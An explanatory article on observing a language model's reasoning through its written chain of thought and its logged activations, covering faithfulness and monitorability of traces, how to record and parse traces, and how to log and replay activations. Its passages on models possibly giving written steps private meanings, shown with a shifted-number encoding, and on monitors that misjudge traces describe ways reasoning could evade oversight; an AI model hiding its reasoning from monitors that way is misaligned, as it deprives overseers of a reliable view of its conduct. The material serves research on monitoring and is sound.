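# Observing a language model's reasoning through its written steps and its logged activations

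## What can be observed while a language model answers

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they give an answer. These steps are called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and they are one of two records an observer can use to try to tell how the model reached its answer. The other is the model's activations, which are long lists of numbers the network computes for every piece of text it processes. Anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can save them. Activations are called "latent" because they are not part of the output.

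Outsiders often have less access than this. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four tiers of access: the internal computation, the raw trace, a processed trace such as a provider's summary of the reasoning, and the explanation shown to the user. Each tier after the first can omit information from the one before it. For example, a summary may leave out hesitations and corrections that would have shown readers how sure the model was.

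Both kinds of record have a short history. In 2016, Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio described probes, small classifiers that predict a property from a network's intermediate layers. The logit lens, which applies a model's output layer to an activation from an earlier layer, dates from 2020. Maxwell Nye and colleagues had models write intermediate results on a "scratchpad" in 2021. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described chain-of-thought prompting, in which worked examples in the prompt lead the model to write out its steps.

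### From one token to the next

In a small word problem, a team has 3 members and recruits 4 more, then each member recruits 2 more. How many people are on the team? After the first round there are 3 + 4 = 7 members. Each of the 7 then recruits 2 others, which triples the team to 7 × 3 = 21.

Before a model processes this question, software splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 3, a family of models from Meta whose weights anyone can download, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. Its version with 8 billion parameters has 32 layers and represents each token position by a vector of 4,096 numbers, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Most of the figures below come from that model.

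One run of the network over its input is a forward pass. It begins by looking up a vector for each token, the token's embedding. The vectors then go through the layers in order, and each layer makes two additions to the vector at every position. An attention block copies information in from the current and earlier positions. A second block, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), then works on each position separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. If h(l,t) stands for the activation in the residual stream after layer l at token position t, then, leaving out some rescaling,

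h(l,t) = h(l−1,t) + a(l,t) + m(l,t),

where a is the attention block's addition, m is the MLP's, and h(0,t) is the embedding. After the last layer, the network multiplies the vector by a fixed "unembedding" matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula (softmax) turns the scores into probabilities.

A full activation log is therefore an array of layers by positions by dimensions. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a text of T tokens, it has 32 × T × 4,096 entries. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) describes such a log, which contains the output of every layer at every token of the written reasoning for a benchmark of school arithmetic problems.

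So far the model has predicted only one token. To write an answer, the surrounding software draws a token from the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) write S_k for the text after k rounds of this loop and M(S_k) for the token the model produces from it, so S_(k+1) is S_k with M(S_k) added at the end.

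This loop explains why the written steps can help. Within a pass, information moves only up through the layers and forward through the positions. A result computed in layer 20 can therefore affect only higher layers, at the same position and later ones, which limits how many operations the network can do in sequence. Writing a token gets around this limit. Once the 7 is in the text, it enters the next pass as an embedding, and all 32 layers can use it.

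### The size of the two records

A choice among 128,256 tokens carries at most log₂ 128,256 bits, or about 17. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits, nearly 3,900 times as much, and a full log holds 32 such vectors for every token. In *A Survey on Latent Reasoning*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2025) similarly compare about 15 bits for a token with 40,960 bits for a vector of 2,560 numbers, and call the difference a "bandwidth gap".

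These are storage sizes, and storage size is not information content. For a token the difference is easy to work out. A token to which the model gave probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so if the model was 99% sure of the 7 after "3 + 4 =", then the 7 carries about 0.015 bits. (It may still be the most useful token in the whole trace, which is a warning against reading usefulness off a count of bits.)

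The best evidence for vectors comes from an experiment by Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*. They kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted a single input vector until the model reproduced a chosen text. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, this worked for passages of up to 1,568 tokens. They also measured how many fewer bits the model needed to encode the text when it had the vector. For passages from books, the reduction averaged 4,866 bits, about 7% of the vector's storage size. For strings of random words, the model could reproduce only 792 tokens, but the reduction was similar, at 4,541 bits. The limit therefore seems to be on how much uncertainty the vector can remove, not on the length of the text.

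This figure is for a vector that an optimiser built for the purpose, and an activation from ordinary use may hold far less recoverable information. The amount also depends in part on the model that reads the vector. When *Progressive Cramming* (2026) repeated the exercise with models cut down to their first few layers, capacity rose with the number of layers kept and with the width of the model.

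The log gives access to results that the network has computed and that a reader of the text would otherwise have to guess. It adds no information beyond the weights and the text, however, since anyone with both can compute the activations afterwards.

### Why neither record is the inference state

An observer is trying to learn the model's inference state, meaning what the model has computed and carries forward at a given point in its answer. Levy and colleagues come close to equating this state with the text. They argue that only tokens persist from one pass to the next. In practice, the software caches intermediate results to save time, but a fresh pass over the same tokens would recompute everything in the cache.

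A language model has been compared to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. The person's memory resets every ten seconds, and in each interval the person can read the board and add one word. Only what is on the board carries over to the next interval, but an observer would see results without the calculations behind them and could misread the person's private abbreviations.

Missing calculations are easy to find in the team problem. For example, the text "7 × 3 = 21" looks the same whether the network multiplied, added three sevens, or recalled the product from training. The idea that a model gives its written steps private meanings is more speculative. Levy and colleagues show that this is possible using the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each term depends on the earlier ones. A program could write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 in place of 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, and still compute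 the sequence correctly by subtracting ten whenever it reads a term and adding ten whenever it writes one. It is not known whether language models do anything similar. Levy and colleagues say that training on ordinary language might incline a model to use words in their ordinary sense.

The token sequence is what persists between passes, but it is a state only for a particular network. Another model would compute something else from the same words, and the text does not contain the results of those computations. The text also depends on random sampling. Suppose the model gives 7 a probability of 90% and 8 a probability of 5%, and 8 is sampled. Every later pass then takes 8 as input, although the activations at the equals sign favoured 7.

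An activation has different limitations. It is a single vector from one layer and one position, so it may not contain the number that the model needs next, which an attention block may fetch from an earlier position. The vector also can't be read directly. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would not change the model's behaviour, so there is no reason to expect the 1,000th number in the vector to mean anything by itself. An observer needs a readout, a method such as a probe or the logit lens that turns the vector into something a person can interpret, and the readout introduces its own errors.

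### Where the 7 could appear

The team problem gives an idea of what to look for in each record around the moment when the model has the 7.

| Position | Written trace so far | What the activations there could contain |
|---|---|---|
| "recruits 4", in the question | Nothing | The 4, perhaps combined with the 3; the sum, if the model adds while reading |
| The equals sign in "3 + 4 =" | The two operands | The 7, in the later layers, as the coming token |
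| The written "7" | The completed sum | At the bottom, the token 7 itself; higher up, perhaps the next operation or even 21 |

The evidence is best at the equals sign. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports probes that recover the correct result of a written step from the residual stream at that token, with 80% to 90% accuracy in the best layers. The logit lens finds intermediate results less often. In *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (2025), which used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the intermediate result was the top-ranked token at some layer between 16 and 27 for 2,799 of 4,401 arithmetic prompts, or 64%. In all of those cases, it reached the top only after an MLP block had added its output to the residual stream. The model may still have computed the result in some of the other 36%, because the logit lens decodes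 every layer as if it represented things in the same way as the final layer, and so misses whatever an earlier layer represents differently.

Activations can also contain content that the model never writes. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers at the AI company Anthropic asked their model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect. Their readout, a refinement of the logit lens, produced the words "halfway" and "done" during the count, neither of which appeared in the prompt or the answer.

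Probe results from the earliest position in the table call for the most suspicion. A probe may find a 7 at "recruits 4" even if the model has not yet done the sum, because the vector may contain only the 4, which occurs with certain sums more often than with others. *Copied, Mixed or Computed* (2026) tested this by swapping activations between pairs of similar problems. At the end of an intermediate value's equation, swapping the whole vector changed the value that the model later wrote in 96% of pairs, and so did swapping only the part that encoded a digit copied from the question. With the copied digit removed, swapping the directions associated with the intermediate value changed the written value in only 2%. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that the model had computed the value at that position before it began to write. At other positions and in other tasks, results do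 appear in the activations before they appear in the text.

### Faithfulness and monitorability

People who use a written trace to oversee a model may want it to be faithful. Faithfulness is the extent to which the trace describes what produced the answer. Li and colleagues count a step as faithful if the activations encode its content and that encoding helps cause the output. For example, the line "there are now 7 members" is faithful if the network represented a 7 and changing that representation would have changed the answer of 21.

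Monitorability is how well an observer can use a record to predict an important property of the model's behaviour, such as whether the model is cheating on a test. Guan, Wang and colleagues stress in *Monitoring Monitorability* that it depends on the observer as much as on the record. Their example is a perfectly faithful trace written in French and read by a monitor that does not understand French. They score a monitor by multiplying the share of real cases it flags by the share of innocent cases it does not flag. A monitor that flags every case scores 0, and one that decides by coin toss scores 0.25.

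Written steps can also be monitorable without being faithful. A monitor can check "3 + 4 = 7, 7 × 3 = 21" line by line and judge correctly every time whether the team total is right, even if the network recalled the 21 from a similar problem and didn't use the steps to reach it. Guan and colleagues conclude that for most practical purposes there is no need to establish faithfulness. That seems right when the monitor can be tested against known outcomes, but less safe to rely on otherwise.

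Li and colleagues looked for the same separation in real models. In their first study, models judged whether pieces of code had security flaws. When the researchers removed a direction linked to the step of identifying a flaw from the activations of a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. A jury of three OpenAI models then graded the analyses, given the code, the trace, the answer and the reference answer. The jury gave the right grade 42% of the time, while always giving the most common grade would have been right 53% of the time. The causal result is borderline (p = 0.051) and does not show that the traces are faithful. The jury's failure is the firmer finding, because the jury had all the material.

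The second study gave models factual questions along with a hint attributed to an authority. A monitor correctly distinguished answers the hint had changed from those it had not, while seven analyses of the activations failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. The monitor's success proves little about the trace, because a rule based only on the final answer did equally well on the same small set of cases.

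## Recording the written reasoning

To record a trace, a researcher gets the model to write one, saves it with the settings that produced it, divides it into steps, and turns the steps into entries that a program can compare. How the researcher does each of these things affects the record, sometimes enough to change a conclusion.

### Getting the raw trace

With an ordinary chat model, the researcher asks for steps in the prompt, for instance with "Work through this step by step, then give the answer on the last line." The model returns the reasoning and the answer as a single text. A reasoning model doesn't need to be asked, because its developer has trained it to reason in writing before it answers. It returns the reasoning in a separate part of the output. OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, according to *A step by step introduction to chain of thought monitorability*.

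Reasoning models and ordinary models write different traces. Meek, Sprejer and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, scored traces on whether they mentioned the factors needed to solve a problem and whether they acknowledged a cue in the prompt. The reasoning model QwQ 32B scored 67.3%, against 42.2% for Qwen 2.5 72B, a larger ordinary model from the same developer. Length may explain part of the gap, since a longer trace can mention more. A newer ordinary model, Qwen 3, also came closer, at 59.2%. Still, a study that pools traces from both kinds of model could mistake a difference in training for a difference between questions.

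Researchers who also want activations need a model with downloadable weights, which gives them the full trace too. DeepSeek-R1 writes an opening marker, the reasoning, a closing marker and then the answer. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that its downloadable gpt-oss models put the reasoning in an "analysis" channel and the answer in a "final" channel. Some variants of DeepSeek-R1 omit the opening marker, according to LightLLM's *Reasoning Parser*, which documents a program that separates the reasoning from the answer. Code that looks for a matching pair of markers could then treat the whole trace as part of the answer. Splitting at the closing marker is safer, and keeping the unsplit output makes it possible to correct mistakes later.

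The main American developers do not return the raw traces of their closed models. No setting in Anthropic's service returns them, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*. Users can get a summary written by a different model, but the newer Claude models omit it unless the user asks for it. OpenAI also offers only summaries, and only on request, for its models up to GPT-6.2. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes the same arrangement for Gemini 3. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, returns its V4 models' chain of thought in a field next to the answer, according to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*.

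Researchers can easily mistake a summary for a raw trace. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its chain of thought verbatim, but the Claude 4 models return summaries, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026). In a blog post from the time of GPT-5, Sean Goedecke still wrote that Claude's service returned the chain of thought verbatim. Comparing token counts can reveal the difference. OpenAI and Google both report how many reasoning tokens a response used, and Anthropic bills for them. If a response used 6,000 reasoning tokens and the returned text has 300, the text is a summary, and anyone who divides it into steps is studying the summariser's style.

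A model may have reasoned even when the reasoning field is empty. By default, the newer Claude models return an empty field and still charge for the full reasoning. Google's *Gemini の思考* tells programmers to expect some reasoning blocks with no summary. In the forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, an apparent OpenAI staff member confirms that o3 sometimes returns no summary, particularly when the request gives the model tools.

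Asking a closed model to repeat its reasoning in the visible answer does not solve the problem. Anthropic warns that several of its recent models may refuse such a request. If the model complies, it writes an explanation for the user, which may differ from its earlier reasoning.

### Saving what produced it

The record should include the full prompt the model received, which is longer than the one the researcher typed. Software wraps the typed question in a chat template that adds markers and often a system prompt (standing instructions from whoever runs the model). *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of what to report. It gives the full prompt for each model, the dated version of DeepSeek-R1, and the name of the company that hosted it. The host matters because different hosts may run the same weights at different numerical precision.

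A record of any hosted model's reasoning should include the date of the request. When DeepSeek introduced effort levels for V4 Pro, a request for low effort ran at high effort, and the company announced that it would change this in August 2026. The same request could therefore produce different reasoning before and after the change.

It is better to save the model's output as token IDs, the numbers that stand for tokens in its vocabulary, than as text. Llama 3's tokeniser encodes "21" as one token, but the model can also write "2" and then "1" as two tokens, which look the same in the text. If the model wrote two tokens and the researcher saves only the text, the tokeniser will produce one token when the researcher later feeds that text back through the model to compute activations. The logged activations will then come from a token sequence that the model didn't write.

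Sampling settings determine how the software picks each token. The software divides the scores by the temperature before the softmax, so a low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens. Top-p restricts the choice to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to p. Boppana and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95 for DeepSeek-R1, and set both to 1.0 for gpt-oss.

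Closed services limit this control. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, users must remove temperature and top-p from any request to a GPT-6 model with reasoning turned on. DeepSeek's service accepts a temperature for its reasoning models but ignores it without an error message, so a script could label traces "temperature 0" when the setting had no effect. The Chinese version of DeepSeek's *thinking mode* page says that one model treats any top-p value below 0.95 as 0.95.

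The seed, the starting value for the random number generator, is worth saving, but it cannot replace a record of the tokens, because running the model again with the same seed may produce a different trace. Different hardware, or a different number of requests processed together, can change the order in which the computer adds numbers, and therefore how it rounds the results. A tiny rounding difference can change a close choice between two tokens, after which the traces diverge.

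Many studies avoid randomness by using greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. The resulting trace may not show how probable the alternatives were. Suppose that after the first round of recruiting, the model has a 60% chance of continuing correctly and a 40% chance of writing "7 + 2 = 9". If the correct continuation begins with the most probable token, the greedy trace will be correct every time, even though about 40 of 100 random samples would contain the error. Estimating a probability p from n samples has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is about 15 percentage points with 10 samples and 5 with 100. A handful of samples can therefore reveal an alternative, but they give only a rough estimate of how common it is.

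Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* that a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model got 85% of 40 puzzles about shuffled objects right, but only 27.5% when they instead drew three samples at a temperature of 0.7 and took the majority answer. If every sample had the same chance p of being right, at least two of three would be right with probability 3p² − 2p³, which puts p at roughly a third. They conclude that the model's reasoning is fragile. It may be, but a fault in extracting answers from the sampled texts could also cause a drop this large, so the failures are worth checking by hand.

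Finally, a study should save the reason the model stopped. OpenAI marks a response as incomplete when it reaches the token limit, which can happen before any visible answer appears, and recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens at first. Boppana and colleagues allowed 30,000. Hard questions tend to produce long traces, so dropping truncated traces leaves a sample that is too easy, while keeping them makes it look as if the model never reached an answer. A study should at least report how many traces were truncated.

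### Dividing the trace into steps

Paragraphs are the simplest unit. Boppana and colleagues split traces at blank lines. This preserves the model's own grouping, but a paragraph can contain one operation or ten, and the number of paragraphs depends on how the model formats its output.

Sentences are shorter and more even in length. A crude sentence splitter will split "3.5" at the decimal point and miss the boundary between two equations on separate lines with no full stop. Li, Yang and colleagues combine line breaks, numbering, punctuation at the end of a sentence, and words such as "therefore", "so" and "thus". The extra cues catch steps that punctuation misses, but they also create some false boundaries, since "so" occurs in phrases like "so far" and "so many".

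Splitting a trace into fixed blocks of, say, 50 tokens requires no rules about language and makes every step the same length. However, the boundaries don't depend on meaning, so one block can end after "7 + 14 =" and the next can start with "21". One extra word near the start of a trace also shifts every later boundary.

Another language model can divide a trace by meaning, and may group three sentences from one calculation into a single step. It may also choose different boundaries on a second run, or make unmarked corrections while copying the text. Asking it only for the number of each sentence that begins a new step prevents the copying errors.

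The remaining option is to have the reasoning model number its own steps ("Step 1", "Step 2"). This makes the boundaries easy to find but slightly changes the task. The model may pad a short solution to fill out the list, or leave out a correction because a numbered list has no natural place for one. OpenAI advises users of its reasoning models not to prescribe every intermediate step. Training can also impose a format. When DeepSeek penalised a model for mixing languages in its traces, the traces became easier to read but performance fell somewhat, according to *A step by step introduction to chain of thought monitorability*. A researcher who needs numbered steps should run some of the questions without them and compare accuracy, length and the number of corrections. The format can also change the activations, which matters when comparing steps across prompts.

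The choice of unit makes a visible difference even in a short trace. Here is a possible two-paragraph solution to the team problem, with each sentence labeled by its function.

| Paragraph | Sentence | Text | Label | Last number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | We need the size of the team after both rounds. | Setup | None |
| 1 | 2 | After the first round it has 3 + 4 = 7 members. | Calculation | 7 |
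| 1 | 3 | Each then recruits 2, so 7 + 2 = 9. | Calculation | 9 |
| 2 | 4 | Wait, each of the 7 recruits 2, so there are 14 new members. | Backtracking | 14 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 + 14 = 21. | Calculation | 21 |
| 2 | 6 | To check, 7 × 3 = 21. | Checking | 21 |
| 2 | 7 | The team has 21 people. | Answer | 21 |

Splitting this trace by sentence gives seven steps, one of which is backtracking. Splitting it by paragraph, with one label each, gives a calculation that ends in 9, then a backtracking step that ends in 21. Half of the steps are now backtracking, and the check, the 7 and the 14 are missing from the record. The 21 first appears in the fifth step when the trace is split by sentence, but in the last step when it is split by paragraph. A study of how long models keep writing after they reach an answer would therefore count two extra steps in the first record and none in the second.

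To check a parser, people mark the boundaries in a sample of traces by hand and compare. Precision is the share of the parser's boundaries that the people also marked, and recall is the share of their boundaries that the parser found. The usual combined score is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose an annotator divides the team trace into its seven sentences, which gives six boundaries. Splitting by paragraph finds one of them and adds no false ones, so precision is 1, recall is 1/6 and F1 is 0.29. A parser that splits by sentence and also before every "so" finds all six and adds two false ones, so its F1 is 0.86.

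Li, Yang and colleagues tested their parser on 350 hand-labelled traces and got an F1 of 0.87, with a range from 0.81 to 0.95. The parser's step count was within one of the human count for 91.1% of traces, but this is a weaker test because a parser can count the steps correctly and still misplace every boundary. They also repeated their analysis with the human boundaries. Their main measure, the share of steps at which the text and the activations agree on whether the model has reached the answer, changed by less than 0.02. This last check is the most useful because it shows whether the parser's errors affect the result, though its outcome does not apply to a study that measures something else.

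### Turning steps into comparable entries

A program that compares answers has to treat "21", "21 people" and "twenty-one" as the same. Normalisation rules do this by stripping units and formatting, turning number words into digits, and reducing fractions to a standard form. Rules that strip too much will also equate 21 with 21%.

Errors in extracting a model's answer from its text can look like errors of reasoning. Li, Yang and colleagues report that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 0% of 40 hard science questions correctly, and 40% after they appended a sentence telling it to verify each step and let it continue. Guessing among the four options would get about 25%, and accuracy well below chance is always a reason to read the raw outputs. The score of zero suggests that the extraction program often found no answer in the text, and that part of the gain came from the model finally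 stating one in a form the program could read.

Finding where an answer first appears is harder than comparing final answers. After each step, Li, Yang and colleagues check whether the correct answer, or a normalised variant of it, has appeared in the trace so far. This check is repeatable and takes little compute, but it cannot distinguish an answer the model endorses from one it merely mentions, such as when it lists the options of a multiple-choice question. It also looks only for the correct answer, so it would miss the 9 in the team trace. Boppana and colleagues give the partial trace to another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and ask which option the writer is heading for. They instruct it to treat a mere mention as neutral and to return "N/A" if the text does not yet lean towards an option. This method handles mentions better, but the reading model may work out the answer itself, even though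 the instructions forbid it.

A model usually labels what each step does, too. Boppana and colleagues used a separate prompt to have Gemini flag steps that show backtracking, a new insight or reconsideration, and told it to flag only genuine changes of course. Searching for words such as "wait" and "actually" takes less computation. This search finds the fourth sentence of the team trace, but it would miss a correction that the model makes without using such words.

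People need to check such labels against their own, and raw agreement between judges can make the labels look more reliable than they are. Li, Yang and colleagues had three judge models sort 300 cases into five types of mismatch between the text and the activations. Any two judges agreed on 77% to 82% of cases. But 82% of all their labels were of one type, so random labelling in the same proportions would have produced agreement about 68% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was only 0.36. The judges' majority label matched the one from the researchers' own algorithm in 24% of cases. Part of the reason is that the judges labelled whole traces while the algorithm labelled steps, the same problem of units as in the team trace.

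Sentence embeddings can be used to compare steps without sorting them into categories. A separate model turns each step into a vector, and a program compares two steps u and v by their cosine similarity, u·v / (|u||v|), which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. This can match "each of the 7 recruits 2" with "all seven members bring in two more people", although they share few words. It is less reliable for numbers, because "7 + 2 = 9" and "7 + 14 = 21" look alike as sentences but are different calculations. Embeddings are therefore better for finding steps on the same subject, and normalised strings are better for comparing their results. An embedding is not an activation of the model under study. The separate model computes it from the text alone, so it would be the same if a person had written the step.

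## Logging the activations

Logging a model's activations requires its weights and enough hardware to run it. Only the developer has the weights of a closed model. For larger open models, a researcher without the hardware can use nnsight, an open-source Python library, to run code on a remote service called NDIF.

The basic tool is a hook, a function that the researcher attaches to one part of the network. Each time that part produces an output, the hook receives it and can copy it. The researcher has to decide which outputs to copy. A researcher who has the token IDs and the weights can recover most of the other outputs later by replay, which means running the finished text through the model again. Otherwise, those outputs can't be recovered.

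### Which vectors to save

Most studies save the residual stream because it contains the sum of everything the layers have added so far, but that sum doesn't show what each block added. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) traces how a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model chooses between short-term and long-term outcomes. The attention output of layer 24 had the largest effect, followed by the MLP outputs of layers 35 and 31. Someone who had saved only the residual stream after layer 24 could have found the preference there, but couldn't have identified which block added it.

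Subtracting the residual streams of two neighbouring layers gives the sum of what the attention block and the MLP added. To separate the two, a researcher can run the layer again on the saved vectors, but only if the log covers every position, since the attention block reads from all earlier positions. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) checked the first part of this calculation, which produces the keys and values (the vectors that later positions use to find and copy information). In six models, the recomputed keys and values were identical to the originals.

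Attention weights, which determine how much each position copies from each earlier one, are harder to get. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* that fast attention programs such as FlashAttention never write the weights out in full, so a hook has nothing to copy. A researcher can instead save the keys and the queries (the vectors that the program matches against the keys) and compute the weights later. In a test on a small Qwen model, however, hooking the queries and keys slightly changed the model's output in 16-bit arithmetic, though most other hooks left it identical.

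The choice of layers is hard to copy from one study to another. Boppana and colleagues saved the activations from every layer at every token and trained a separate probe for each layer. They could read the final answer from the second half of the layers in DeepSeek-R1, but from the last three quarters in gpt-oss. The best layer also depends on the purpose. In the Qwen model, probes for the preference were most accurate at layer 26 (99.2%), while adding a vector to the activations changed the model's choices most at layers 19 to 22.

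A log of one layer can't show at what depth a result first appears. If the log covers every position, a researcher can use the model's weights to compute all the higher layers from it, but not the lower ones. A sensible compromise is to save every layer for a few hundred prompts, find the layers where the property of interest is readable, and save only those layers for the remaining prompts.

Logging fewer token positions offers the largest savings. Many studies keep only the last prompt token, which gives one vector per question, taken just before the model starts to write. Which token comes last depends on the chat template. In the Qwen model, four tokens separate the user's turn from the model's. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that activations for short-term and long-term choices overlapped heavily at the first of these tokens and separated cleanly by the last. Logging only the last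 token of the question itself would have missed that clean separation.

Keeping only the last token's activations from each step gives a series of vectors that follows the written trace. But in the team problem, the sentence "After the first round it has 3 + 4 = 7 members." ends a few tokens after the equals sign, so the log would miss the position where probes recover arithmetic results best. The log would also become useless if the researcher divided the trace differently, for example into sentences instead of paragraphs. Averaging the vectors over each step takes the same space and includes every token, but the researcher can't tell from the average which token carried the signal.

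Logging the activation at a single token position may not be enough. When Boppana and colleagues trained simple probes to predict the final answer from one token's activation, accuracy was near chance. Probes that learned to weight and combine activations from many positions succeeded, but they require logging all of those positions.

Finally, the model's numerical precision limits what the log can record. Most open models run in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps eight significant binary digits. Between 64 and 128, it can represent only multiples of 0.5. If an entry in the residual stream is 100 and a block adds 0.2, the entry stays at 100, and subtracting the logged value before the block from the one after it gives 0. Converting the log to a 32-bit format (FP32) afterwards doubles its size without recovering the 0.2. A researcher interested in small contributions should save the block's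 own output or run the whole model in FP32. FP16, the other common 16-bit format, keeps eleven binary digits but can't represent numbers above 65,504. Larger values become infinity, which is most likely to happen at the first token, where activations are often unusually large.

### How much space a log takes

The size of a log is tokens × layers × dimensions × bytes per number, times the number of quantities saved at each layer. A model with 32 layers of 4,096 dimensions at 2 bytes needs

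32 × 4,096 × 2 = 262,144 bytes per token.

A study with 32,000 traces of 234 tokens each has about 7.5 million tokens, so saving the full residual stream takes 1.96 TB. Saving the attention and MLP outputs as well would triple that. Saving one layer at every token takes 61 GB, which fits on a laptop. Saving one layer only at the ends of five steps per trace takes 32,000 × 5 × 8,192 bytes, or about 1.3 GB, which is 1,500 times less than the full residual stream.

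Traces of 234 tokens are short for a reasoning model. At these dimensions, a single trace at the 30,000-token limit of Boppana and colleagues would take 7.9 GB. Even a partial log is too large to send back with an ordinary response. Schmitt-Ulms's *Extracting hidden states from vLLM* gives the example of four layers over about 8,000 tokens, which take 268 MB. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, therefore writes the vectors to a file and returns the file's location.

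### Capture during generation, or replay

A researcher can copy activations while the model writes, or replay the text by running it through the model again afterwards. Replay is much faster. During generation, each pass produces only one new token per request, and the GPU spends much of its time fetching weights and cached results from memory. In replay, the whole text is already known, so one pass can process thousands of tokens in parallel. Engineers call this prefill, and they call token-by-token generation decode.

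In exact arithmetic, logging during generation and replaying the finished trace give the same vectors, because the activations at each position depend only on that position and earlier ones. Replay produces one extra vector per trace, because generation stops before the model processes the last token it produced.

The token IDs must match exactly, because retokenising the text can produce different tokens from those the model wrote. For this reason, NVIDIA's *Dynamo v1.3.0*, a release of its software for serving models, added a route that accepts and returns token IDs. The full template must match too, since every later position can attend to it. Some reasoning models' templates delete the reasoning from finished turns, so reapplying the template can remove the trace. The weights must also be the same version at the same precision.

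Even then, prefill and decode can produce different values, because computers round and the two add numbers in different orders. Lorup (2026) measured this effect in *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache*, using 200 difficult science questions and a 14-billion-parameter model derived from Qwen 2.5. Lorup compared keys and values built token by token with those from a one-pass replay of the same token IDs, then let the model continue from each.

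| | BF16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|
| Median difference between the two sets, relative to their size | 1.2% | 0.0004% |
| Continuations that differed | 166 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Final answers that differed | 49 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Correct answers, token by token / replay | 93 / 95 | 92 / 92 |

Repeated replays matched one another exactly, so repeating a replay does not reveal the problem. Feeding the tokens in one at a time reproduced the original keys and values bit for bit in all 12 cases that Lorup tested, but it is slower.

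A difference of about 1% is probably harmless to a researcher who only wants to read activations, because the text is fixed and a rounding error can't change a word and alter the rest of the trace. (The experiment measured keys and values, but the model computes those directly from the residual stream.) The difference matters more when a researcher cuts a trace at step 3, replays it and asks the model to continue, because the continuation may differ from what the original run would have produced.

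In *The Illusion of Equivalence*, Chodavarapu and Xu (2026) made a related comparison on three open models, generating text in FP16 with and without the cache of earlier results. The texts always diverged, and they too found that FP32 removed the differences. They report that the cached version was more accurate in eight of nine conditions. This is hard to explain by rounding alone, and Lorup found no such tendency.

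Other settings also change the rounding. In *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026), a rerun in the same process matched at only 30% of positions. It matched at every position after the researchers disabled one of NVIDIA's attention routines. The lengths of other requests in the same batch also matter, according to *BlockLock* (2026). Batch-invariant routines, which keep the order of addition fixed, are a possible remedy. In *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (2026), replay and resumed generation agreed exactly when the researchers used these routines. But with vLLM's batch-invariant mode on, Lorup still got different text for 3 of 10 prompts depending on whether the prompt ran alone or beside a copy of itself.

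In a mixture-of-experts model, a small router sends each token to a few of many MLP blocks. If the choice between blocks is close, a rounding difference could send the token to a different block and change the vector by much more than 1%. NVIDIA's software can return the routing choices along with the tokens.

Replay from text fails for a model that passes activations from one token to the next outside the text, such as the one described in *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026). An ordinary one-pass replay does not reproduce that model's cache, though three passes in a row came within about 1.2% of it. A monitor that has to stop a response before it is finished also needs live capture.

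### Three billion tokens from Kimi K2 Thinking

Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes replay on a very large scale. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, wanted to train a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into simpler features. The activations would come from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open reasoning model with a trillion parameters. Goodfire estimated that training on a model of this size would take billions of tokens.

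The run logged activations at a single layer for 3 billion tokens, about half the length of English Wikipedia. The compressed vectors took up about 33 TB, or 11,000 bytes per token, and each further layer would have added about as much again. A node of eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second while logging. At that rate, one node would have taken 60 hours, and ten nodes took six. A simpler approach on the same hardware would have taken closer to a week, and at 100 tokens per second the job would have taken nearly a year.

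Goodfire made small changes to SGLang, an open-source program for running models. It generated the texts beforehand and logged activations only during prefill, so it could ignore CUDA graphs. These are prerecorded sequences of GPU instructions that mainly speed up decode and make it hard for a hook to act selectively.

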